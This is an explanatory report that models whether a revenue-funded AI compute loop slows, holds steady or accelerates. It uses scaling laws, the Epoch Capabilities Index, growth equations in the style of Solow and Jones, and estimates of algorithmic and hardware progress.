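# Whether log-linear scaling laws make a revenue-funded compute loop self-limiting

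## The loop, the scaling law and the question

In a revenue-funded compute loop, a company sells the use of an AI model, spends the revenue on computing power (compute), trains a better model with it and earns more revenue from that model. Whether the loop speeds up, keeps a constant pace or slows down as it grows depends on how much capability the company gains from extra compute and how much more customers pay for extra capability. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by about the same factor. How much more customers pay for extra capability is far less settled, and much of the disagreement about the loop is about this question.

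### The three links

OpenAI presents the loop as its business strategy. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that investment in compute produces stronger models, stronger models bring wider adoption, and adoption brings the revenue for the next round of compute. She reported that OpenAI's computing capacity and annualized revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Capacity, measured by the electric power it needs, rose from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then to about 1.9, while revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion.

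The figures fit the loop, but they could also arise because a company short of chips sells more whenever it gets more chips, even if its model stays the same. Friar herself describes the match as one between compute and the ability to serve customers. Her gigawatt figures do not separate training compute, which a company uses to make a model, from inference compute, which it uses each time somebody runs the model. Only training compute belongs to the second link of the loop in its simplest form, while inference compute is closer to a cost of sales.

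Even that division has become less clear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more compute to generate intermediate steps before it answers, and reports large gains from it in mathematics, software engineering and science. It adds that more compute in initial training still improves models.

Revenue also has not paid for everything so far. In a second OpenAI essay, *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar named private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as supports for growth. Investors can fund a loop for some years before its own revenue has to pay for it.

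### What a logarithm costs

Log-linear scaling is the pattern in which each tenfold rise in training compute adds about the same number of points to a capability score. With invented numbers, and ten points for each tenfold rise, it looks like this:

| Training compute | Capability score | Compute added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9 |
| 100 | 120 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 900 |

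The score is S = a + b × log₁₀(C), where C is training compute and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute adds b points to the score.

The philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to these poor returns on compute in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). One of his examples is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first full "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The chart shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising in straight lines, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so equal gains in accuracy need exponentially more compute. He also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

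A frontier generation here means the step from a leading model to its successor at about ten times the training cost. Each GPT step was nearly two such generations (70 is ten to the power 1.85). A tenfold step implies a yearly growth factor of about 4.6 if it takes 18 months (10 to the power 12/18) and about 3.2 if it takes two years. The Forethought essay cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold step takes 20 months.

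### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

The phrase "scaling law" usually refers to a power law rather than to log-linear scaling. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and recorded the loss of each. Loss measures prediction error, and is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. They found that loss falls as a power law. When compute is well allocated, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, so a tenfold rise in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89.

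Each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by a fixed amount under log-linear scaling, whereas under a power law it cuts the loss by a fixed proportion. With an exponent of 0.05, three tenfold increases take a loss of 3.00 to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. The improvements of 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26 shrink slowly enough that the two patterns are hard to tell apart over a few steps. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

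Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Kaplan's group had recommended spending most of a tenfold increase in compute on a larger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann's group concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, roughly 3.2 times each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and more than four times the text, and it outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla's smaller size also made it cheaper to run, which matters to a company that pays for training and inference out of the same revenue.

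They also wrote the loss as the sum of three terms: a constant E for the unpredictability of language, a term that shrinks with model size, and a term that shrinks with the amount of text. E is a floor, so more compute can reduce only the part of the loss above it. The improvement from each tenfold increase in compute therefore shrinks faster than under a pure power law. Only experiments can show how far any such curve extends, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope differs between experimental regimes and that the law is a local fit rather than a theorem.

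None of this implies that capability scales log-linearly with compute. Loss is a technical measure that customers don't pay for, and a small drop in it can accompany a large change in what a model can do, or hardly any. The evidence for the log-linear pattern in capability is also looser than the evidence for the power law in loss, which comes from hundreds of controlled training runs. Much of the capability evidence comes from comparing finished models that differ in more than their compute.

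The 2022 result illustrates another idea the loop needs, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A better recipe raises effective compute just as a larger compute budget does. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the 2020 recipe would need 1.75 times as much compute to match the 2022 recipe's loss for models the size of GPT-2, and 4 times as much for models the size of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. According to the Epoch figures cited in the Forethought essay, training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year.

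Ord comments that cheaper algorithms lower the price of every step by the same factor, so each step still costs the same multiple of the one before. That seems right, but a further price cut every year may matter a good deal to a loop, particularly if it comes from outside progress, meaning gains in algorithms or in computation per dollar that do not depend on the firm's own revenue.

### A ruler for capability

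Below, points per tenfold rise are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A single benchmark is a poor measure because models soon score near 100 per cent on it, and because accuracy changes at different speeds on different tests.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability S, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(S − D))), an S-shaped curve that passes through 50 per cent where capability equals difficulty. A statistical fit estimates S, D and α together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes. As a model's index rises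 from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so any regularity between the index and compute is an empirical finding.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Log-linear scaling would produce a linear rise like this because compute multiplies every year, but better algorithms and the move to reasoning models also contributed, so the slope on compute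 alone needs a separate estimate.

It is debatable whether the intervals mean anything. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they come from the assumed S-shaped curve, much as intervals of IQ come from the assumed bell curve. A different curve would fit the same results about as well and space the models differently. Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends partly on the choice of axis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, compares its scores with "time horizons", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The logarithm of the horizon was roughly linear in the score, so each equal gain on the index multiplied task length by roughly the same factor.

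### Loop strength

Much of this trouble cancels out in the loop. The central quantity here is the elasticity of revenue to training compute, meaning the percentage change in revenue caused by a one per cent change in compute. This report calls it loop strength, written ε. It is the product of revenue's response to capability and capability's response to compute. If Epoch relabelled its scale so that every gap had twice as many points, the same increase in compute would add twice as many points, but each point would bring half the percentage gain in revenue, leaving the product unchanged. Stretching or bending the scale doesn't change the product either, as long as both responses refer to the same models. A poor scale causes errors when someone extrapolates one of the responses beyond the models that exist.

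If each ten-point gain in capability requires ten times as much compute, as in the table, and doubles revenue, then ε is log 2/log 10, or about 0.30. If each ten-point gain instead raised revenue tenfold, ε would be 1.

The possible outcomes differ in how the growth rate changes over time, which is easy to confuse with growth itself. Revenue of 100, 200, 300 and 400 in successive years rises by the same amount each year, but its growth rate falls from 100 to 50 to 33 per cent. Revenue of 100, 200, 400 and 800 grows by 100 per cent every year, which is steady exponential growth. Revenue of 100, 200, 600 and 2,400 grows by 100, 200 and 300 per cent, so its growth is accelerating. A loop is self-limiting if, without continued improvement in something outside it, its growth rate falls as it grows. Such a loop can still become very large.

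### Why the logarithm might choke the loop, and why it might not

A simple example shows why the loop seems bound to stall. Suppose three successive models cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion to train, and each brings in $10 billion a year more than the one before. Annual revenue would be $10 billion, then $20 billion, then $30 billion, enough to cover the cost of the second model but not the third. As the Forethought essay notes, computer scientists usually consider a method a failure if it needs exponentially more resources for linear gains.

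The flaw in the example is the assumption that equal steps in capability are worth equal amounts of money. Ord grants that financial returns may rise very quickly with technical quality, in which case they could scale well with resources even though quality scales badly. Profits could then pay for one training run after another until power, chips or data ran short. One reason to expect this, given in *Intelligence = log(Compute)* by the anonymous blogger "just a tourist", is that much work has thresholds. A coding assistant that handles ten-minute tasks is a convenience, while one that reliably handles several hours of work can take over a job somebody would otherwise do, yet the two may differ by only a few benchmark points. If value rises exponentially with capability, and capability is the logarithm of compute, the exponential cancels the logarithm and value is proportional to compute.

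The blogger calls this a toy equation, and it hides the constants that determine the outcome. Let revenue be proportional to e^(kS), with S = b × ln(C), where b now counts points per unit of the natural logarithm. Then revenue is proportional to C^(kb), and kb is the loop strength. The two curves cancel exactly only when kb equals 1. Task length suggests that k could be large. Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when it launched the index, but customers need not pay in proportion to task length. Revenue is exponential in capability whatever the value of kb, but a tenfold rise in compute doubles revenue if kb is 0.3 and multiplies it by sixteen if kb is 1.2.

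## The simplest model and its three outcomes

The simplest model uses one equation for the growth of compute to show when the loop slows, keeps a steady pace or accelerates. It leaves out investors, rivals and outside progress, so the firm pays for every chip from its own revenue. This isolates the effect of loop strength, ε.

### Building the equation

Let C be the firm's stock of compute, and suppose the firm always trains its models with the same share of it. As before, capability is S = a × ln(C) and revenue is proportional to e^(bS), so revenue is proportional to C^ε, with ε = ab. (The letters a and b take the place of the earlier b and k, since k stands for something else below.)

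The firm spends a fixed share of its revenue on new compute, at a fixed price. It then buys kC^ε of compute a year, where k combines the share, the price and the firm's revenue when C is 1. Hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete, so the firm loses a fraction δ of its stock each year. The stock changes at the rate

dC/dt = kC^ε − δC

and dividing by C gives its growth rate:

growth rate = kC^(ε−1) − δ

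The growth rate, before wear, is what the firm buys divided by the stock it already has. If ε is below one, the exponent ε − 1 is negative and the growth rate falls as the stock grows. With ε at 0.30, for example, a firm whose stock grows tenfold buys only twice as much, so its growth rate before wear falls to a fifth of what it was. If ε is one, C drops out and the growth rate is constant. If ε is above one, the growth rate rises with the stock.

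Economists have long used equations of this kind for whole countries. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, wrote the growth of a nation's capital as dK/dt = s × f(K), where K is capital, f(K) is output and s is the share of output invested. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same dividing line at one in a model of AI progress, and note that "output" in their model can stand for a single AI firm's revenue. One of the loops they describe runs from capability to output to training compute and back to capability. Its strength is the product of the elasticities at each step, just as ε is the product of a and b here.

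### Solving the three cases

Without wear, dividing both sides by C^ε and integrating gives an exact solution. From a starting stock C₀, compute after t years is

C(t) = [C₀^(1−ε) + (1−ε)kt]^(1/(1−ε))

when ε differs from one, and C₀ × e^(kt) when it equals one. Setting C₀ and k to 1 gives every loop the same initial growth rate, and only ε then separates them:

| Year | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.2 |
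|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | no finite value |

The formulas for the three columns are (1 + t/2)² for ε = 0.5, e^t for ε = 1 and 1/(1 − t/5)⁵ for ε = 1.2. At ε = 0.5, yearly growth falls from 125 per cent in the first year to 44 per cent in the fourth. At ε = 1 it is 172 per cent every year, and at ε = 1.2 it rises from 205 per cent to about 3,100 per cent. The three values are close together after one year, but after four the largest is nearly 350 times the smallest, so a short record of fast growth is weak evidence about ε.

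If hardware wears out, a loop with ε below one eventually stops growing. Purchases rise more slowly than the stock, while wear rises in proportion to it, so wear catches up with purchases at C = (k/δ)^(1/(1−ε)). If a quarter of the hardware wears out each year and ε is 0.5, the stock levels off at 16. It reaches 4.8 after four years, 9.9 after ten and 14.1 after twenty. With ε at 0.9 and everything else the same, it levels off at about a million.

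Halving the price of chips doubles k, and at ε = 0.5 this raises the final level fourfold. Growth speeds up while the stock moves to the new level, then fades. In his Nobel lecture, Solow described the same effect in national economies, where a country that permanently raises its investment rate reaches a higher level of output but grows faster only for a while. One price cut or one generous round of investment therefore can't keep such a loop growing, though a price cut every year might.

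At ε = 1, the stock grows exponentially at rate k − δ, or shrinks if k is less than δ. In this case, a higher k permanently raises the growth rate.

A loop with ε above one has a threshold instead of a final level. The stock grows only if it exceeds (δ/k)^(1/(ε−1)). Below that, wear exceeds purchases and the stock shrinks. In the example with ε = 1.2 and k = 1, wear of 25 per cent a year puts the threshold at about 0.001, far below the starting stock, and only delays the divergence from year 5 to about year 5.75. But if k is 0.2, because the firm reinvests less or pays more for chips, the threshold is 3.05, and a starting stock of 1 shrinks even though ε is above one. Outside investors can lift such a firm past the threshold when its own revenue could not.

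Chance can also affect the outcome. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) concludes that large enough random deviations from the trend may prevent a divergence that the equation without randomness predicts. In a loop with a threshold, this could happen if a run of bad years pushed the stock back below the threshold.

It would be a remarkable coincidence for ε to equal exactly one. Solow criticized a family of growth models for depending on this, writing that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. But he was writing about the very long run. Over four years, the example above gives a stock of 38 at ε = 0.95, 55 at ε = 1 and 87 at ε = 1.05. Over the period most business plans cover, a firm with ε near one would look much like one growing exponentially.

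### The shape of the revenue function

Loop strength is constant in the model above only because each extra point of capability raises revenue by the same percentage. For other revenue functions, it changes as the score rises. At any given score, the loop strength ε equals a times the proportional rise in revenue from one more point.

| Revenue is proportional to | Loop strength ε | Growth without wear |
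|---|---|---|
| S (linear) | a/S, falling to zero | Slows |
| S^n (a power) | na/S, falling to zero | Slows in the end |
| e^(bS) (exponential) | ab, constant | Depends on whether ab is below, at or above one |
| S × e^(S/a) | 1 + a/S, falling towards one | Accelerates without diverging |
| e^(cS²) (steeper than exponential) | 2acS, rising | Accelerates in the end, and diverges |

In a linear case with a and k both equal to 1, revenue is 1 + S. A firm with a stock of 1 buys 1 unit of compute a year. With a stock of 10, it buys 0.33 units a year for each unit it has, and with a stock of 100, only 0.056. The claim that logarithmic returns must make the loop self-limiting rests on this decline, and it is correct when revenue is linear in S.

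If revenue grows as a higher power of capability, the loop can accelerate for some time, but it still eventually slows. For example, if revenue is proportional to S⁵ and a is 1, then ε is 5/S. It stays above one until S reaches 5, when compute is about 148, and falls to 0.5 by S = 10, when compute is about 22,000. For any polynomial, ε eventually falls below one, because compute is an exponential function of capability and an exponential eventually outgrows any polynomial.

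The opposite can happen if revenue rises more steeply than an exponential. If revenue is proportional to e^(0.05S²), again with a = 1, then ε is 0.1 × S. Somebody who measured ε when compute was 148 would get 0.5 and conclude that the loop was self-limiting. But when compute reached 22,000, ε would be 1 and rising.

Real revenue functions can change shape as capability increases. If customers pay far more once a model can take over whole jobs, revenue will rise steeply around that level of capability and could rise more slowly beyond it. Loop strength would then rise above one for a while and fall back. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and stress that acceleration at one time does not imply permanent acceleration.

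An ε above one does not always lead to infinite compute at a finite date. If compute grows at speed f(C), adding a small amount dC takes time dC/f(C), and the sum of these times from the starting stock to infinity is either finite or infinite. With f(C) = C^1.2, the sum is finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) highlights f(C) = C × ln(C), for which the sum is infinite. Compute then grows doubly exponentially, as the exponential of an exponential, so its growth rate rises without limit but compute never becomes infinite. In the revenue loop, this corresponds to revenue proportional to S × e^(S/a), where ε is always above one but falls towards one as compute grows.

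Ord infers that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a divergence, because a divergence depends on the whole curve, including parts that nobody has reached. He still counts an elasticity above one as limited evidence for a divergence. Acceleration is easier to establish, because if ε is above one over some range and nothing else changes, the growth rate rises over that range.

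### Why the capability score drops out

The score S does not appear in the growth equation, so another measure of capability, such as the time horizon, would give the same ε. Epoch AI estimates that a gain of about five points on its index corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. If a tenfold rise in compute adds ten points, it multiplies the horizon by four, so the horizon is proportional to C^0.60, a power law, whereas the index rises with the logarithm of compute. If the same rise in compute doubles revenue, revenue is proportional to the square root of the horizon, and ε is again 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. On the index, compute appears to have poor returns and revenue appears to grow exponentially with capability. On the horizon, compute appears more productive and revenue less responsive to capability, though the firm's accounts are the same.

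Ord points out that in models where AI capability directly drives its own growth, the choice of scale can determine whether capability grows faster than exponentially, since the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows only linearly. The choice does not affect whether capability diverges in finite time, as long as neither of the two scales being compared can stay bounded while the other grows without limit. Measuring compute and revenue avoids much of this difficulty because both have natural units. At ε = 1, the same growth is exponential when measured in compute and linear when measured in index points.

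Ord treats scales with a ceiling as the exception. The average time a system runs between failures can go to infinity, while its accuracy can only reach 100 per cent. If customers pay for accuracy on a fixed set of tasks, perfect accuracy is worth a finite sum, and once a model achieves it, more compute can't raise revenue from those tasks. Loop strength then falls to zero whether performance is measured by accuracy or by time between failures, and the firm has to find harder tasks to sell.

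### What divergence in finite time means

At ε = 1.2, compute in the example becomes infinite before the end of year five. Because no firm can own infinite compute, at least one of the model's assumptions must fail by then, and it may fail much earlier.

Solow calculated when a national economy's output would become infinite. He assumed that output rises as K^1.05, where K is capital, so 20 per cent more capital yields a little over 21 per cent more output. He noted that such a small departure from constant returns might be impossible to detect. If the country invests a tenth of its output and its capital is initially worth about a year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. He warned against taking such calculations literally.

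Solow's rule also applies to the loop. Without wear, compute diverges after 1/((ε − 1) × g) years, where g is the initial continuous growth rate. With an ε of 1.05, that takes 200 years at the 10 per cent rate at which Solow's economy starts. OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, a continuous rate of about 110 per cent, which shortens the time to 18 years. This is the report's own calculation, and it assumes that revenue alone paid for OpenAI's growth, which it did not.

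The equation also assumes that the firm turns revenue into compute, and compute into a better model that earns more revenue, without delay. But building data centres and training models takes months or years. Ord, writing about AI systems that help build their successors, proves that a feedback loop cannot diverge in finite time if each turn takes at least some fixed minimum time. Only finitely many turns fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however fast the gains per turn increase.

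The delay changes the numbers a great deal. Suppose the firm in the example can reinvest only once a year, so that each year's stock is the previous stock plus its ε-th power:

| Loop strength | Year 4, continuous reinvestment | Year 4, yearly reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 16 |
| 1.2 | 3,125 | 26 |

At ε = 1.2, the yearly version reaches 76 after five years, by which time the continuous version has no finite value. The yearly version still accelerates, with its growth rate rising from 100 per cent in the first year to 192 per cent in the fifth, but it stays finite, and most of the gap between the loops over the first four years disappears. The continuous equation correctly shows whether the growth rate rises or falls, but it badly overstates how quickly a strong loop would pull away from a weak one, unless the firm could also shorten each turn of the loop.

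The equation uses a fixed price for compute, but a very large buyer pushes the price up. If the price rises by 0.3 per cent for each one per cent increase in the firm's purchases, purchases in a loop with an ε of 1.2 grow only as C^(1.2/1.3), or C^0.92, and the loop becomes self-limiting. Demand is also finite, and even a constant growth rate would reach that limit fairly soon. Revenue of $20 billion that tripled every year would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, in under eight years (again the report's own arithmetic).

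A model that diverges can still be useful before such limits take effect. Ord compares it to exponential growth, which often describes the beginning of an S-shaped curve well. A diverging curve may fit for only a few years but cover several orders of magnitude of growth in that time. In the continuous example, compute grows 3,125-fold before year four, and a firm that achieved a small part of that growth would already have changed its industry.

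### A published equation for capital

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use nearly the same equation for capital:

dK/dt = rK^ζ − δK − χ(I)

K is the capital an AI developer can deploy, r is the intensity of reinvestment, ζ is the returns exponent and δ is the rate of depreciation. The last term, χ(I), is spending on operations and compliance, which rises with capability I. If compute is proportional to capital and χ is zero, this equation is the same as the loop's, with r in place of k and ζ in place of ε. If χ were a fixed share of revenue, it would lower r and leave ζ unchanged.

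According to the abstract, this coupling "yields singularity only for ζ>1 above a critical manifold", where the manifold is a boundary in the space of parameters. The condition on ζ agrees with the solutions above for capital itself, but the location of the boundary is less convincing.

In their worked case, Jafari and colleagues assume that ζ is above one and that r exceeds δ. But with χ at zero, capital grows only if r × K^(ζ−1) exceeds δ, so the right test depends on the firm's starting capital as well as on r and δ. Suppose ζ = 1.2, δ = 0.25 and r = 0.3, with capital in billions of dollars. The threshold is then about $0.4 billion, so a firm with $1 billion grows and a firm with $0.2 billion shrinks, although r exceeds δ for both. Whether r exceeds δ also depends on the unit of money. If the same capital is recorded in millions, r becomes 0.075, which is smaller than δ, but the threshold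 is still about $0.4 billion and the $1 billion firm grows exactly as before.

Jafari and colleagues define the critical manifold as the set of parameters at which the feedback from capability to its own improvement has a total elasticity of exactly one. That total adds the effects of capability on algorithms to the effects of compute, data and energy. It doesn't include the capital stock, and ζ matters only indirectly, through how fast those resources grow along with capital. In their framework, capability can diverge even with all resources frozen if the algorithmic feedback is strong enough, so a singularity in capability doesn't require a ζ above one. The elasticity also depends on the scale used to score capability. For example, a score that grows exponentially has an elasticity of one, while its logarithm grows linearly and has an elasticity of zero.

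They are also wrong to conclude that, in the worked case, capability grows extremely fast without diverging if ζ is above one but the feedback from capability is weak. Their own lower bound implies that it diverges. When the feedback elasticity is one, capability grows at a rate of at least a(t), which depends on capital, and they state that the sum of a(t) up to the date when capital diverges is infinite. Capability must therefore pass every finite level by that date. The same result follows more directly in the revenue loop, since ln(C) goes to infinity whenever C does.

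Jafari and colleagues' most relevant result for a revenue-funded loop points towards slower growth. They find that capital grows exponentially at most in a more detailed version of the model, where the price of compute rises with demand, expansion has increasing costs, and borrowing cannot exceed a fixed multiple of capital. This version also assumes that profit is a concave function of capital, so each extra dollar of capital adds no more profit than the one before. The result excludes the case of ζ above one that they work through later.

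The assumptions of limited borrowing and rising prices are plausible. The concavity assumption is harder to accept because it applies to compute, energy, data and labour at a given level of capability. In the revenue loop, more capital buys more training compute, which raises capability and the price customers will pay. Profit could then rise more than proportionally with capital, even if every input has diminishing returns at fixed capability. Whether it does depends on how strongly revenue responds to better models, which the concavity assumption leaves out.

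## Adding steady progress in algorithms and chips

Cutting the price of chips every year has a lasting effect on a loop with ε below one, while a single cut does not. Each yearly cut makes up for the growth the loop loses as it gets larger, so a loop that would stall alone can grow exponentially at a steady rate.

### The steady rate

Let B be the firm's yearly budget for training compute, H the computation a dollar buys and A the efficiency of its algorithms. Effective compute is A × H × B, and revenue is proportional to (A × H × B)^ε. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so if A, H and B grow at rates g_A, g_H and g, effective compute grows at g_A + g_H + g. Revenue grows at ε times that rate. The budget is a fixed share of revenue and grows equally fast, so

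g = ε(g_A + g_H + g)

and solving for g gives

g = ε(g_A + g_H)/(1 − ε)

These are continuous rates, the natural logarithms of yearly growth factors. Suppose that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computation. Then g_A is 1.10 and g_H is 0.31, and a fixed budget buys 4.11 times as much effective compute each year. With ε at 0.3, the budget grows at a rate of 0.3 × 1.41/0.7 = 0.61, which multiplies it by about 1.8 each year. With ε at 0.5, it is multiplied by about 4.1 each year.

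The division by 1 − ε reflects repeated reinvestment. At ε = 0.3, the 4.11-fold gain in effective compute multiplies revenue by 1.53. Spending the extra revenue on compute multiplies revenue by another 1.14, spending that gain multiplies it by another 1.04, and so on. The product of all these factors is 1.83.

| Loop strength ε | Budget, yearly factor | Training compute, yearly factor | Effective compute, yearly factor |
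|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.37 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 37 | 111 |

Here the firm buys all its compute anew each year, but the earlier model with a stock of chips leads to the same steady rate. If the stock grows faster than that rate, revenue can't keep up and purchases fall relative to the stock. If it grows more slowly, cheaper chips and better algorithms raise purchases relative to the stock.

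At ε = 1 the first equation becomes g = g_A + g_H + g, which has no solution unless outside progress is zero. Each round of reinvestment adds as much growth as the one before, so the rounds never add up to a finite rate. The constant growth that the simplest model gave at ε = 1 therefore requires algorithms and chip prices to stay constant, and any steady outside progress makes growth accelerate. When ε is above 1, each round adds more growth than the last, and the formula gives a negative number, which cannot describe a growing firm. The formula's answers are already implausible at ε = 0.9, where budgets would grow more than 300,000-fold a year.

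The top row of the table, where the budget never grows, is close to a case in Lu's *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026). With a constant supply of power, total compute grows linearly if efficiency stays the same and exponentially if efficiency keeps doubling. An earlier version of the argument, Lu's *The Race to Efficiency* (2025), includes an example in which a model's loss must fall by about a third. According to its equation, that takes about 3,000 years with no gains in efficiency, 20 years if efficiency doubles every two years and six years if it doubles every six months. Lu measures efficiency per unit of energy rather than per dollar, but a 4.11-fold yearly gain is also about one doubling every six months.

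Lu concludes that continued scaling requires such doublings. For a revenue-funded loop, this holds only if ε is below one. A loop with a higher ε could keep growing without them, as long as it started above its threshold.

### If progress slows or stops

If a continuous growth rate halves, a gain that took one year takes two. Annual algorithmic progress then falls from a factor of 3 to 1.73, and hardware progress from 1.37 to 1.17.

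| Outside progress | Yearly budget growth, ε = 0.3 | Yearly budget growth, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1.83 | 4.11 |
| Hardware progress halves | 1.71 | 3.51 |
| Hardware progress stops | 1.60 | 3.00 |
| Algorithmic progress halves | 1.45 | 2.37 |
| Algorithmic progress stops | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Both stop | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A halt in algorithmic progress does more harm to the loop than a halt in chip progress only because algorithms have been improving faster. In the formula, a one per cent gain in either has the same effect.

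The table shows long-run growth rates, which the loop takes some years to reach. If algorithmic progress stops overnight in the version with a stock of chips, no wear and ε at 0.5, revenue growth drops at once from 4.1 to 2.4 times a year, because better algorithms no longer raise revenue directly. The firm keeps buying chips with the revenue it already has, so growth then declines gradually, to an annual pace of 1.8 times after one year and 1.5 times after three, on its way to 1.37. A halt in hardware progress causes no immediate drop, because it affects only new purchases and the chips the firm already owns are as good as before. A loop that has lost its outside support could therefore look fairly healthy for a year or two.

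### The parallel with Jones

In Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, steady growth also depends on an input that keeps growing for reasons outside the model. As Cunningham and colleagues present it, researchers improve technology, and the level of technology affects how quickly further improvements arrive. Let φ be the percentage rise in the flow of improvements when technology is one per cent better, and λ the percentage rise when there are one per cent more researchers. If φ is below one, technology grows steadily at λ × g_L/(1 − φ), where g_L is the growth rate of the research workforce. For example, if λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and the workforce grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 8 per cent a year. With a constant workforce, technology's growth rate falls towards zero.

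The term 1 − φ in Jones's model corresponds to 1 − ε in the loop. The growing input in his model is researchers, who correspond to the loop's improving algorithms and chips.

The parallel also raises doubts about treating g_A and g_H as constants. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that φ is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so progress in chips probably depends on growing research effort too. For algorithms, they assume that research effort has been tripling each year, about as fast as algorithmic efficiency has grown. They base this partly on staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown two- to threefold a year and cannot keep doing so for long. If research effort grew half as fast, algorithmic progress would eventually be half as fast too, unless AI systems did enough of the research to make up the shortfall.

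### How fast compute, algorithms and chips are improving

The rates of 3 and 1.37 come from Epoch AI's published trends as of May 2026. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses these rates alongside fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Other estimates of that growth are between fourfold and fivefold, although Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on models since 2024 are scarce.

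Spending has grown more slowly than compute because chips have improved. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, divide fivefold annual compute growth by 1.4-fold annual hardware progress and find that investment grew 3.57-fold a year. They put algorithmic progress at 2.8-fold a year and treat both kinds of progress as available to everyone, including developers with small fixed budgets. By this report's arithmetic, a loop with those rates of progress could sustain 3.57-fold annual growth in spending from revenue alone only if ε were about 0.48. This is not an estimate of ε, because outside investors paid for much of the spending.

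Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. For pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the common figure is about threefold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, account for gains of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all the techniques that go into a model combined. Such a wide range suggests that researchers do not yet agree on what to measure.

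For hardware, Epoch AI has since estimated that the computing performance a dollar buys rose by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A firm planning from the first 18 months would have expected far too little progress, and the rate over the next 18 months is probably too high to project forward.

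Epoch AI uses peak performance from specification sheets, which can differ substantially from performance on real workloads. Its prices also cover only the chips, while a data centre also needs buildings, power and networks, which may not get cheaper as quickly. If the loop's spending covers all of these, g_H would probably be lower.

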